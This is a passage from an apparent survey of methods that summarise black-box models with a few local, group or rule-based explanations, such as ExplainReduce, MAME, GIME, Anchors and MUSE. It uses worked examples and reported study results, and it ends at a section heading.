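Li, Cummings and Mintz avoid the greedy approximation in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2022; first version 2020). They write the selection as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, and give it to commercial software that can find a provably optimal solution.

In Li and colleagues' scheme, each explanation has a centre and a radius, and it applies to the cases inside. The analyst sets the maximum number of explanations, K, and a minimum fidelity $\varphi$. The program then finds the set that covers the most cases, provided that each explanation in the set matches the black box's label on at least a share $\varphi$ of the cases it covers. Li and colleagues judge a set by its worst explanation because they have medical uses in mind, where a good average could hide one explanation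 that fails for a group of patients.

The program has a yes-or-no variable for whether to keep each explanation, another for whether the set covers each case, and a third, $z_{ij}$, for whether explanation $i$ covers case $j$. The fidelity requirement is a ratio (matching cases divided by covered cases), which integer programs can't handle directly. Li and colleagues multiply out the denominator to get a sum:

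$$\sum_{j} \bigl(\mathbb{1}[g_i(x_j) = f(x_j)] - \varphi\bigr)\, z_{ij} \;\ge\; 0$$

With $\varphi = 0.9$, each covered case adds 0.1 if the explanation matches the black box and subtracts 0.9 if it doesn't, so an explanation needs nine matches to offset one mismatch.

The 2020 version has no constraint requiring an explanation to cover every case inside its radius, so the program can meet the fidelity requirement by leaving out some of the cases the explanation gets wrong. Suppose an explanation matches the black box on 60 of the 100 cases inside its radius. The program can count only 66 cases as covered, the 60 matches and six of the mismatches, for a fidelity just above 90%. A user who applied the explanation to all 100 cases would be wrong about 40 of them, and could not tell which cases the program had left out without knowing the black box's output. If the reported fidelities are based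 on the program's own assignment of cases, they are too high for a user who relies on the radius.

Li and colleagues tested the method on medical data from 779 people, of whom 548 had Parkinson's disease or a related condition and 231 were healthy. One random forest predicted whether a person had the disease. Another sorted people into five classes, four of which were patterns of progression identified by clustering. On both tasks, integer programming covered more cases than submodular pick at every budget.

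Comparisons with global explanations were less one-sided. On the five-class task, the method reached a fidelity of about 90% with $\varphi = 0.9$ but covered only 40–50% of people. Two kinds of global decision tree reached about 70% and covered everyone. If an uncovered person counts as a failure, the selected explanations reproduce the black box's label for only about 36% to 45% of people, well below the trees. They are more useful than the trees to someone who would rather have no explanation than a wrong one, provided the radii show which people are covered. On the two-class task, the global trees were at least as good on both fidelity and coverage.

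The quality of the candidate explanations also mattered. Li and colleagues designed their own method for local explanations, which filters out uninformative features before fitting. With the same selection program, its explanations gave about 4% higher fidelity than LIME's on the two-class task and about 5% better coverage on the five-class task.

Exact selection is slow because it needs a variable $z_{ij}$ for every pair of explanation and case. One explanation for each of 779 people already requires about 607,000 variables, and doubling the number of people quadruples that number. Li and colleagues describe the program as practical to solve with commercial software. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that it took hundreds or thousands of seconds on the same hardware where submodular pick and their own method, ExplainReduce, took seconds. An hour of computing may be acceptable for a summary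 that an analyst prepares once. Li and colleagues' method also works only for classifiers and needs a meaningful distance between cases.

### Five explanations against 500

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on 12 datasets, six with numerical outputs and six with class labels. The data included air quality, used car prices, spam and simulated particle collisions. The black boxes included neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. The candidate explanations came from several local methods, such as LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over points near a case.

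One test of ExplainReduce used synthetic data with four clusters of cases, each generated from a known linear formula with noise added to the outputs. The method selected four explanations whose coefficients closely matched those of the original formulas, and it assigned most test cases to the right explanation. This shows the method can recover a simple structure when there is one, though few real models divide into such clear parts.

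On most of the 12 datasets, about five explanations gave an error on unseen cases close to that of the full set of 500, and sometimes lower. The error fell quickly over the first few explanations and hardly changed after five. All three objectives did better than random selection, and the minimum loss and balanced objectives usually gave the lowest errors. Seppäläinen and colleagues used the balanced objective in their comparisons with other methods because it also came close to the coverage of the objective designed to maximise coverage.

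Five explanations can predict better than the 500 they come from, probably because a local explanation can fit its own case closely but neighbouring cases badly. With the full set, a new case gets the explanation for the nearest training case, even if it fits the new case badly. Selection removes explanations that work for only one case and keeps those that fit many.

An analyst doesn't need to generate an explanation for every case before selecting a few. Seppäläinen and colleagues selected five explanations from random samples of different sizes, and the error levelled off as the samples grew. They chose 500 as the default sample size. Sampling saves a lot of time with methods such as LIME.

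ExplainReduce compared its balanced objective with submodular pick, the integer program, and GLocalX, which merges local rules into a global set. It matched or beat all three on nearly every dataset, though GLocalX did slightly better on one of gamma-ray telescope signals. However, the integer program and GLocalX apply only to classification, and submodular pick ran only on LIME's explanations. Neither submodular pick nor the integer program aims for the lowest average error, which was one of the main measures of success and part of what ExplainReduce optimises. The tests involved no human participants, so they do not show whether people can use the five explanations.

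### When one formula predicts better than many

The Adult dataset contains census records for 48,842 people, and the black box was a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A single global linear model had a lower error on unseen people than the full set of local linear explanations. On the training cases, however, the global model covered only about 60%, and both the local explanations and the small sets selected from them had higher coverage and lower error.

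The two results measure different things. Coverage on the training cases assumes that the user knows which explanation fits each case best, but an analyst can work this out only from the black box's output. For unseen people, Seppäläinen and colleagues used the explanation attached to the nearest training case, which may not be the best one. A single global formula avoids this problem because there is only one explanation to use.

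The local explanations probably lost their advantage partly because of poor choices between them, but that may not be the only cause. Explanations fitted to individual people may also reflect details that do not recur in others. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could measure the error on unseen people again, using the best-fitting explanation for each person. If the local sets then beat the global formula, the explanations were good enough and poor choices between them caused the loss.

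The three car formulas show how much the choice can matter. P and R together cover all four cars and have an average error of 0.75, but only if the user applies P to the first three cars and R to the fourth. A user who chose between them at random would have an average error of 3.75, nearly twice that of Q alone. If the user picks the right formula with probability $p$, the average error is

$$\frac{3\,(6 - 5p) + 9\,(1-p)}{4} = \frac{27 - 24p}{4}$$

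This falls below Q's error of 2 only if $p$ is greater than about 0.79. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, but real users fall on both sides of it. In the user study by Gao and colleagues, participants matched 68% to 96% of cases to the correct explanation, depending on the method and dataset.

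## Learning one explanation for each group of cases

A groupwise method fits one new explanation to all the cases in a group, whereas a selection method reuses explanations that were each made for a single case. The new explanation can suit the group better than any member's own because it minimises the error over the whole group.

The curve $x^2$ illustrates the gain. Suppose each local explanation describes such a small neighbourhood that it is the tangent to the curve at its case. On an interval of width $w$, the best tangent to select is at the midpoint, with a root-mean-square error of $w^2/\sqrt{80}$. The best-fitting line has an error of $w^2/\sqrt{180}$, which is a third lower. It has the same slope as the tangent but sits slightly higher, so it crosses the curve twice instead of lying below it everywhere except at the midpoint. From 0 to 1, four fitted lines are about as accurate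 as five tangents (errors of 0.0047 and 0.0045).

The gain depends on LIME's neighbourhood width, σ. A local line fitted to a neighbourhood about as wide as the group could be almost as good as the group's own line. But an analyst usually sets σ before knowing how large the groups will be, and one width can't suit both large and small groups.

### Clustering the cases or the explanations

Once an analyst knows the groups, fitting an explanation to each is easy. The hard part is finding groups on which the model behaves alike. *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models* uses two simple procedures as baselines:

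- Cluster-then-explain groups the cases by their features, using K-means (an algorithm that puts each case in the group with the nearest average), and then fits one explanation to each group.
- Explain-then-cluster first produces a local explanation for every case, then groups similar explanations and averages each group.

Cluster-then-explain forms its groups without using the black box. Suppose the black box computes $|x-0.3|$ for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its output falls until 0.3 and then rises. With two groups, K-means splits the range at 0.5. A line fits the upper half perfectly, but the lower half contains the turn, and the best line there has an error of 0.068. Explain-then-cluster groups the inputs by local slope, which is −1 below 0.3 and +1 above it, so the split falls at 0.3 and a line fits each group perfectly.

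But explain-then-cluster ignores where the cases lie and how well the averaged formula fits them. Suppose the output falls again as the input goes from 0.6 to 1. The slope is now −1 at both ends of the range, but the two lines are at different heights. A method that compares only slopes would merge the two ends, and the averaged line would be wrong by about 0.3 on every case in the group. The user would also have to remember a region made of two separate pieces. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that ExplainReduce also ignores where the cases that share an explanation lie.

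Formulas with different coefficients can also make similar predictions. Heavy cars tend to have large engines, so a formula that relies on weight and another that relies on displacement may predict nearly the same mileage for most cars. Clustering the explanations by their coefficients would still put these two formulas in separate groups.

An advantage of clustering explanations instead of cases is that contributions to a prediction all share the prediction's units. Features come in different units, so an analyst who clusters cases has to decide how a difference in one feature compares with a difference in another. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) clustered explanations, under the name "supervised clustering", to find groups of people for whom a mortality model predicted similar risks for similar reasons. According to *ReasonX* (2026), most methods for explaining groups, sometimes called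 cohorts or profiles, still cluster local explanations.

### How MAME merges explanations into a tree

Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, form the groups and fit the explanations in one optimisation. Their method, MAME, starts with a separate explanation for each case and gradually forces explanations to merge. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises

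$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{z\in N_i}\pi_i(z)\bigl(f(z)-\theta_i^{\top}z\bigr)^2+\alpha_i\|\theta_i\|_1\Bigr]+\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|_2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the list of weights that explains case $i$, and $N_i$ is the set of altered copies of that case. The first term is LIME's weighted error, and the second is the Lasso penalty. The third adds up the distances between the explanations of linked cases, where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of each link and $\beta$ scales the whole penalty.

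At $\beta = 0$, nothing pulls the explanations towards each other, so the solution is the set of ordinary LIME explanations. An invented example with one feature shows the effect of raising $\beta$. Three cases have best weights of 2, 3 and 8. The error for each case is the squared distance between its assigned weight and its best weight, and case 2 is linked to cases 1 and 3.

| Penalty β | Weight for case 1 | Weight for case 2 | Weight for case 3 | Separate explanations |
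|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 7.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 1 |

The weights become exactly equal because the penalty is proportional to the distance between them. A penalty on the squared distance would weaken as two explanations became more similar, so their weights would never become exactly equal.

The penalty also distorts the weights. At $\beta = 2$, cases 1 and 2 share a weight of 3 rather than their best shared weight of 2.5, because the link to case 3 pulls the weight upwards. MAME therefore uses the penalty only to decide the groups, then refits each group without it. In the example, this gives weights of 2.5 and 8.

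The algorithm starts with a tiny $\beta$ and raises it by 1% at each step. When two linked explanations become almost identical, it records a merge and never reverses it. The merges form a tree with a local explanation for each case at the bottom and, if the links connect all the cases, one global explanation at the root. The algorithm makes only one round of updates at each value of $\beta$. On the AutoMPG data, this was about ten times faster than solving each step fully and gave similar explanations.

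A user sets K by choosing a level of the tree. Someone who wants four explanations takes the level with four groups, and can later move down a level to see one of them split. The other groups stay the same, so the user doesn't have to learn a new set. But an early merge remains at every higher level, so the four groups may not be the best possible four.

When no expert supplied links between cases, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the cases by the black box's output and linked each one to the next. The NeurIPS conference accepted their paper, *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), but its published reviews include criticism of this choice. One reviewer pointed out that a model can give two cases the same output for very different reasons. For example, a heavy new car and a light old one might both get 20 miles per gallon. Another reviewer called the need for links the method's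 biggest weakness and worried that false links could produce neat groups that users would trust too much. The researchers acknowledge in the published paper that the links bias the tree, particularly at its lower levels.

### Tests of MAME

The main comparison was with Two Step, which uses the same kind of penalty to merge finished LIME explanations and then takes the median of each group. Two Step is a form of explain-then-cluster, since it doesn't use the black box's outputs again after producing the local explanations. The comparison therefore shows how much MAME gains by keeping those outputs in its objective.

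Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues explained a random forest and a neural network on each of five datasets. They measured how well an explanation predicted the change in the model's output between a fixed baseline input and an unseen case. MAME had the lowest error in seven of the ten comparisons. Its error was 2% lower than Two Step's for random forests and 8% lower for neural networks. It was 11% lower than submodular pick's for random forests and 34% lower for neural networks.

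These figures average over all levels of the tree, including levels with far more groups than a person would likely read. In the preprint, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also reported fidelity by number of groups. For neural networks, MAME had higher fidelity than both alternatives with few groups on the four classification datasets, and about the same fidelity as Two Step on the car dataset. For random forests, the results were mixed on data with only numerical features. They suggest that selecting varied local explanations may be enough when the black box is fairly simple.

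The study with non-experts found much larger differences. Thirty data scientists from three technology companies, none of them experts in finance, acted as loan officers. The black box was a random forest that used 22 financial features to predict whether an applicant would repay a loan. Each participant saw four group explanations from one method, with ten participants per method. They matched each of ten applicants to the most similar group and guessed the repayment probability the model would predict.

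| Method | Mean squared error of the guesses | Typical error in percentage points | Correct groups out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAME | 0.033 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Submodular pick | 0.110 | 33 | 2.9 |
| Two Step | 0.109 | 33 | 0.7 |

Both of MAME's advantages were statistically significant, but the reason for them is unclear. Someone guessing at random would choose the right group 2.5 times out of 10, so participants who used Two Step did much worse than chance. They may have judged similarity by something other than how much each feature contributed to the prediction, which was the measure used for scoring. The display also showed each group's average predicted probability, so a participant who found the right group could give that average as the answer without using the feature weights. The study therefore shows that MAME's groups were easier to use, but it is weaker evidence that participants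 understood the formulas.

The expert study used four years of sensor data from pumps in 2,500 oil wells. The black box was a neural network that predicted one type of failure. An expert chose the level of the tree with four groups because the data contained four prominent groups of manufacturers. Two of MAME's groups consisted mostly of the same type of pump from different manufacturers. One of these two groups contained pumps from two manufacturers that the expert knew to be better producers, and the explanations agreed with what engineers had observed in the field.

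In a second test, the expert said which pumps should have similar explanations, and Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues turned this into 2,155 links. The published paper describes all four resulting groups as completely homogeneous, but the preprint describes two of them as small and mixed. Because the links pulled the pumps' explanations together, finding linked pumps in the same group is weak evidence that the black box treats them alike. Two Step received the same information and produced more mixed groups, which suggests that MAME uses it better. The researchers did not ask the expert to predict the model's output in either test.

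### GIME's joint objective

GIME, the method Gao and colleagues propose, fits K explanations from the start, whereas MAME reaches K by merging many. In its simplest version, GIME assigns each case to one group and fits one formula for each group, minimising the total LIME error over all cases. If K equals the number of cases, the result is the same as running LIME separately on each one.

That version says nothing about where a new case belongs. GIME therefore replaces the fixed assignments with probabilities:

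$$\min_{\Theta,\Psi}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ik}\sum_{z\in N_i}\pi_i(z)\bigl(f(z)-\theta_k^{\top}z\bigr)^2+\lambda_1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Omega(\theta_k)+\lambda_2\,\Omega(\Psi)$$

The weight $p_{ik}$ is the probability that explanation $k$ applies to case $i$. A formula with parameters $\Psi$ calculates it from the case's features alone, so the user doesn't need the black box's output. The probabilities for each case add up to one, so the method can't reduce the total error by leaving out difficult cases. The last two terms penalise explanations and regions that are hard to read.

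The explanations and the regions depend on each other, so GIME optimises them in turn. It starts with K-means groups and fits an explanation to each, as cluster-then-explain does. It then holds the explanations fixed and adjusts the regions by gradient descent, changing the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. Next it holds the regions fixed and refits the explanations, and it repeats these two steps. Gao and colleagues found that this gave better solutions than applying gradient descent to everything at once.

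For $|x-0.3|$, the alternation can correct the K-means split at 0.5. A simplified version moves each training case to whichever line fits it better. The first reassignment moves the boundary to about 0.26, because the upper line perfectly fits most of the cases just below 0.5. Refitting then gives the exact line for the lower group. After a few more rounds, the boundary settles close to 0.3 and the error almost disappears. GIME has less freedom because its regions have to follow a formula that works on new cases. Like other alternating methods, it can also stop at a grouping that neither step improves even though a better one exists.

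### Fidelity on six datasets

Gao and colleagues tested GIME on three text datasets, with the language model BERT as the black box, and on three tabular datasets, with support vector regression. They limited explanations to 50 words for text and five features for tables. For each unseen case, a simulated user chose the explanation most likely to apply. The researchers compared that explanation's predictions with the black box's on ten altered copies of the case, weighted by closeness to the original. The table shows the root-mean-square errors. The column for selected explanations gives the better of the results from LIME and MAPLE, both with submodular pick.

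| Dataset | K | Selected | MAME | Explain-then-cluster | Cluster-then-explain | GIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 0.318 | – | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.271 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 20 | 0.450 | – | 0.370 | 0.408 | 0.365 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 10 | 0.328 | – | 0.406 | 0.388 | 0.318 |
| AutoMPG | 4 | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.368 | 0.157 | 0.127 |
| Wine quality | 10 | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.346 | 0.283 | 0.236 |
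| Crime in communities | 10 | 0.282 | 0.493 | 0.515 | 0.288 | 0.240 |

GIME had the lowest error on every dataset. It improved on the next best method by 15% to 19% on tabular data and by 1% to 12% on text. MAME has no results for text because it ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes.

Fitting an explanation to a group is not always better than selecting one. The selected MAPLE explanations had lower errors than both simple clustering procedures on the newsgroup and crime data. Of the two clustering procedures, cluster-then-explain had much lower errors on all three tabular datasets, while explain-then-cluster did better on film reviews and sentences. MAME, which merges explanations while tracking the black box's outputs, also had higher errors than cluster-then-explain on all three tabular datasets.

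The comparison does not show how much of GIME's advantage comes from better explanations and how much from better assignments. GIME learns a rule for assigning new cases, but the clustering procedures and MAME don't, so Gao and colleagues tried three rules for each of those methods and kept the one that worked best on validation data. That is a reasonable substitute, but those methods had not optimised their explanations for the chosen rule.

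For text, the study also measured how often the explanation and the black box gave the same label. On film reviews, GIME matched BERT's label 77.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for explain-then-cluster, the best alternative. On the newsgroup articles, GIME matched the black box 80.8% of the time and MAPLE 77.7%. Both tasks had only two labels, yet even the best summary's label differed from the black box's about a fifth of the time.

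GIME's output for the cars is the set of four formulas described earlier. American cars with many cylinders make up 43% of the data, and the other three groups make up 19% each. The predictions for the largest group change least with the cars' attributes. A single formula is probably enough for so many cars because the black box's output also varies least within that group. In the two groups whose formulas give cylinders almost no weight, the number of cylinders correlates less strongly with the black box's output than any other attribute does. This is limited support for the formulas, because correlations and linear formulas miss the same kinds of non-linear effect.

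The groups for text are harder to describe. Gao and colleagues label the largest group of film reviews as descriptions of plots, and its characteristic words include "plot", "funniest" and "horrible". They label the second largest as general descriptions, and its words include "movie", "love" and "worst". A review can easily contain words from both lists.

### When more explanations predict worse

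On the cases used to fit a summary, the best possible error never rises with K, because an extra explanation can go unused. But when Gao and colleagues varied K from 5 to 25 and tested GIME on unseen newsgroup articles, its fidelity improved at first, then slowly declined once K passed 15.

One likely cause is that each explanation is learned from fewer cases. The training set contained 1,079 articles, or about 72 per group with 15 groups and 43 with 25. Each explanation still used 50 words. With so few articles, some of the weights will reflect coincidences that do not recur elsewhere.

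The $x^2$ example can show this effect if the black box's output also has small irregular fluctuations of typical size $s$ that no line can follow. With $n$ training cases, the squared error in describing the underlying curve is roughly

$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{1}{180K^4}+\frac{2Ks^2}{n}$$

The first term is the error from using straight lines, which shrinks as K grows. The second is the error from estimating two numbers for each line from only $n/K$ cases, which grows with K. With 100 cases and $s = 0.05$, the error is 0.075 for one line, 0.021 for two, and 0.015 for three or four. It rises to 0.020 for eight lines, only slightly below the error for two.

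Wrong assignments are another possible cause, since more groups give more chances to pick the wrong explanation. The newsgroup experiment does not separate the two causes, covers only one dataset, and shows a small decline. In the tests by Seppäläinen and colleagues, the error on unseen cases levelled off after about five explanations and did not clearly rise.

So cognitive load and fidelity do not always conflict. Reducing K from 25 to 15 on the newsgroup articles would give the user less to read and slightly more accurate predictions. But 15 explanations of 50 words each still contain 750 weights. Most people would reach their limit long before extra explanations stopped improving fidelity, so within the range they can manage, fewer explanations still mean lower fidelity. An analyst who measures fidelity on held-out cases before choosing K can rule out values that add reading without improving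 fidelity.

### Recent work on regional explanations

Research since GIME has questioned whether local explanations are a sound starting point for explaining groups. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 if feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 if it is positive. When feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 have no effect. Local Shapley values, a widely used way to divide a prediction among its features, can still give them credit because the calculation averages over other values of feature 6, including positive ones. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME also has trouble identifying the right features in this model. If an analyst clusters explanations with this fault, the group explanations will have the same fault.

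Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much worse each prediction becomes when a model trained without a given feature replaces the full model. It clusters cases by the resulting profiles and gives each group its average profile. A new case joins the group whose members are closest to it in the original features. Amoukou and Brunel note that cases with similar profiles may be far apart in those features, so this step can put a case in the wrong group. The profiles also measure how useful each feature is for predicting the true answer, so a user can learn from them which features matter in a region, but not what the black box will output.

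*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) learns a region of inputs together with a region of outputs. Inputs inside the first region lead to outputs inside the second with high probability, and inputs outside the first lead to outputs outside the second. This gives the user a definite prediction for new cases, but the prediction is only as precise as the output region. *ReasonX* instead lets the user define the group by fixing some features and leaving others open, then explains the model for all cases that meet those conditions.

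*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) splits the data in a way that is easier to read. It divides cases step by step on the values of individual features to find regions where different explanation methods agree. In the paper's example, the model computes $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, where $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Raising $X_1$ by one unit changes the output by +3 or −3 depending on $X_2$, so the average effect over all cases is zero, and a global explanation could make $X_1$ look irrelevant. Splitting on $X_2$ gives two regions in which the effect of $X_1$ is constant and every method gives the same number.

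Herbinger and colleagues say that a useful partition should not contain too many regions, but complete agreement between methods can require many. In the example, $X_3$ and $X_4$ are also correlated, which causes a second disagreement. Removing both requires splitting on $X_2$ and $X_3$, which produces four regions for a model with only four features.

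## Summaries made of rules

A rule pairs a condition with an outcome, such as "if the car weighs less than 2,500 pounds, the model predicts good mileage". The condition states when the rule applies, so a user can check a new car's weight to see whether the rule covers it. A local linear formula has no such condition, which can mislead readers. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a later paper by the team that developed LIME, gives the example of a review classifier for which LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight, because the sentence it was explaining contained "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make the prediction more positive.

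### How Anchors finds a rule

An anchor is a rule whose conditions are almost enough on their own to settle the black box's output. For the review, the anchor is "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the model predicts a positive review". Changing the other words almost never changes the prediction. For a rule $A$ that applies to case $x$, Ribeiro and colleagues define

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\bigr], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

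Here $D$ is a distribution of altered copies of $x$, and $A(z)$ is 1 if copy $z$ satisfies the rule. Coverage is the share of copies that satisfy the rule. Precision is the share of those copies that the model gives the same label as $x$, so it measures fidelity only where the rule applies. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least 95%, and the method searches for the anchor with the highest coverage.

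The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds conditions from the case one at a time. To score a candidate rule, the method holds its features fixed, varies the rest, and counts how often the label stays the same. Testing every candidate thoroughly would take too many calls to the black box, so the method uses a bandit algorithm, which spends most of its samples on the candidates that are hardest to separate. It also keeps the ten best candidates at each step instead of one, so it can recover from a poor early choice. Each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

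Some of the rules are very short. For a model of loan defaults, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or below, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, one anchor included being male and black. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that this model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

### What people could predict from an anchor

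Twenty-six students with some training in machine learning took part in the user study. For models of income and rearrest, they first browsed ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, then a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They were told to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

| Explanations seen | Income: answers that were correct | Income: cases answered | Rearrest: answers that were correct | Rearrest: cases answered |
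|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

Anchors were also quicker to use. Participants took 10 to 19 seconds per prediction with anchors and 24 to 38 seconds with LIME. In a separate task, they predicted a model's answers to questions about two images. With anchors, 93% and 99% of their predictions were correct, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME. Twenty-one of the 26 participants preferred anchors.

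But the students with anchors answered fewer questions. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough share of all cases that each group predicted correctly. After one explanation of the income model, this was 61% with LIME and 43% with an anchor, and LIME was also ahead in the other five comparisons. However, students with LIME gave wrong answers on 28% of the income cases, while students with an anchor gave none. Anchors therefore suit a user for whom a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction. After two explanations, both groups were wrong on about 8% of the income cases, so anchors no longer had this advantage.

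### What a precise rule leaves out

Precise rules often apply to few cases. In tests on three datasets with three models each, the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of unseen cases. This limited coverage results partly from requiring high precision rather than from using rules. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a LIME user who answered only when the formula gave a confident prediction, with the confidence threshold tuned to match the anchors' precision. That user covered between 1.5% and 21.6% of cases, and neither method consistently covered more.

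To summarise the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues adapted submodular pick to choose the K anchors that together cover the most cases. Ten anchors covered about half of the cases, far more than one anchor can, but a user who reads only those ten would still have no explanation for the other half.

Anchors are least useful near a decision boundary. For one man in the income data, the model gave a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and race. Few other people would satisfy all nine. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be better in such cases, because its weights at least show which features raise the predicted probability and which lower it. An anchor lists jointly sufficient conditions but doesn't show how much each contributes.

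The Alan Turing Institute points out that Anchors also has to divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. In the loan example, a credit score of 650 falls outside the rule even if the model treats 649 and 650 almost identically.

### Two-level rules in MUSE

Anchors starts with single cases, so its rules may not fit together into a complete account. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, a method that learns a whole set of rules at once. MUSE builds on the same four researchers' earlier method from *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), which has the same form and objective.

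A MUSE summary has two levels. The outer conditions define a subspace, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise. Within each subspace, a few inner rules give the model's label based, for instance, on the patient's symptoms. Several rules can share one outer condition, so a reader can find the right subspace and then check only the rules inside it.

MUSE scores a set of rules on fidelity, interpretability and unambiguity. Unambiguity means that exactly one rule should explain each case.

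| Property | What the objective rewards |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Fewer cases where a rule's label differs from the black box's |
| Unambiguity | Fewer cases that satisfy more than one rule, and more cases that satisfy at least one |
| Interpretability | Fewer conditions in total, and fewer features that appear in both outer and inner conditions |

The method maximises a weighted sum of these rewards. In the experiments, it could use at most 20 rules, five subspaces, and seven conditions in any outer or inner part of a rule. It chose conditions from a list of combinations that each held for at least 1% of the data, so it could not use a rule for a very small group.

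Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that their search reaches at least about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because an empty set of rules can satisfy it. The objective subtracts each penalty from its largest possible value to keep every term positive. An empty set has no errors, overlaps or conditions, so it gets the maximum score on every term except the one for covering cases. With equal weights, its total is more than a fifth of the best possible score. The case for MUSE therefore has to come from its experimental results.

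### How two rules can contradict each other

An invented example shows why unambiguity needs its own term. A black box labels 100 cars as having good or poor mileage, and a summary of it contains two rules:

- If the car is light, the model predicts good mileage.
- If the car dates from before 1975, the model predicts poor mileage.

| Cars | Number | Rules that apply | Black box predicts good mileage |
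|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 1975 or later | 30 | Weight | 30 |
| Light, before 1975 | 20 | Both | 8 |
| Heavy, before 1975 | 35 | Year | 0 |
| Heavy, 1975 or later | 15 | Neither | 9 |

The rules assign opposite labels to the 20 light cars from before 1975, and no label to the 15 heavy cars from 1975 or later. To calculate fidelity, an analyst needs a way to label both groups. When rules conflict, MUSE uses the one that agrees more often with the black box, here the year rule (85% against 76%). For cases that no rule covers, it uses the label the black box gives them most often, here good mileage.

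With these additions, the summary matches the black box on 86 of the 100 cars. It matches on all 65 cars covered by exactly one rule, but on only 21 of the other 35. A reader who sees the two rules without the procedures for conflicts and gaps cannot reproduce this 86% agreement, because the rules alone give no usable answer for those 35 cars.

Suppose the analyst replaces the weight rule with "if the car dates from 1975 or later, the model predicts good mileage". Fidelity is still 86%, but exactly one rule now applies to each car. An objective that measured only fidelity would score the two summaries equally, although the second is much easier to use.

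### Fidelity, size and reading time

Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a five-layer neural network that predicts depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. They compared MUSE with interpretable decision sets, which are unordered rules without MUSE's outer level, and Bayesian decision lists, which the reader reads in order until a rule applies. With an average of ten conditions per rule, MUSE matched about 80% of the network's labels, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well. In their 2017 paper, they had reported about 85% for the same comparison and found that five subspaces gave about 85% agreement, whereas LIME needed about 20 local explanations to match that.

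Ten conditions per rule is still a heavy load. A set of 20 such rules would contain 200 conditions, counting an outer condition once for each rule under it. Someone who read them all without error would still mispredict the network's label for 15% to 20% of people.

MUSE's rules covered 95% to 98% of cases, and the measure of overlap was 1% to 2%. Interpretable decision sets did equally well on both measures. Decision lists have no gaps or overlaps because their rules have a fixed order, but the later rules are harder to understand because each applies only if all the earlier ones do not.

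In the user study, 33 people each saw one type of summary and answered five questions about it. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to get the label "healthy" and, if not, what else would have to be true.

| Summary | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 89.2% | 231 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 83.7% | 369 |
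| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78 |

The last row comes from another 11 people, who saw a version of MUSE in which the features mentioned in the question defined the subspaces. This halved the time they needed. A user can customise a summary in the same way by choosing the features for the outer conditions. But someone with several questions would then have several summaries to read, and whoever chooses the features could draw attention away from other features.

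Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the summary, not the neural network, so a participant who correctly read a wrong rule would get full marks. The study therefore shows that people can read MUSE's rules quickly and accurately. Unlike the Anchors study, it did not test whether they can predict the black box. Lakkaraju and colleagues also planned a comparison with LIME, but found that people could hardly answer such questions from LIME's explanations. They instead asked 12 people which method they would rather use for these questions, and all chose MUSE.

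### Merging local rules with GLocalX

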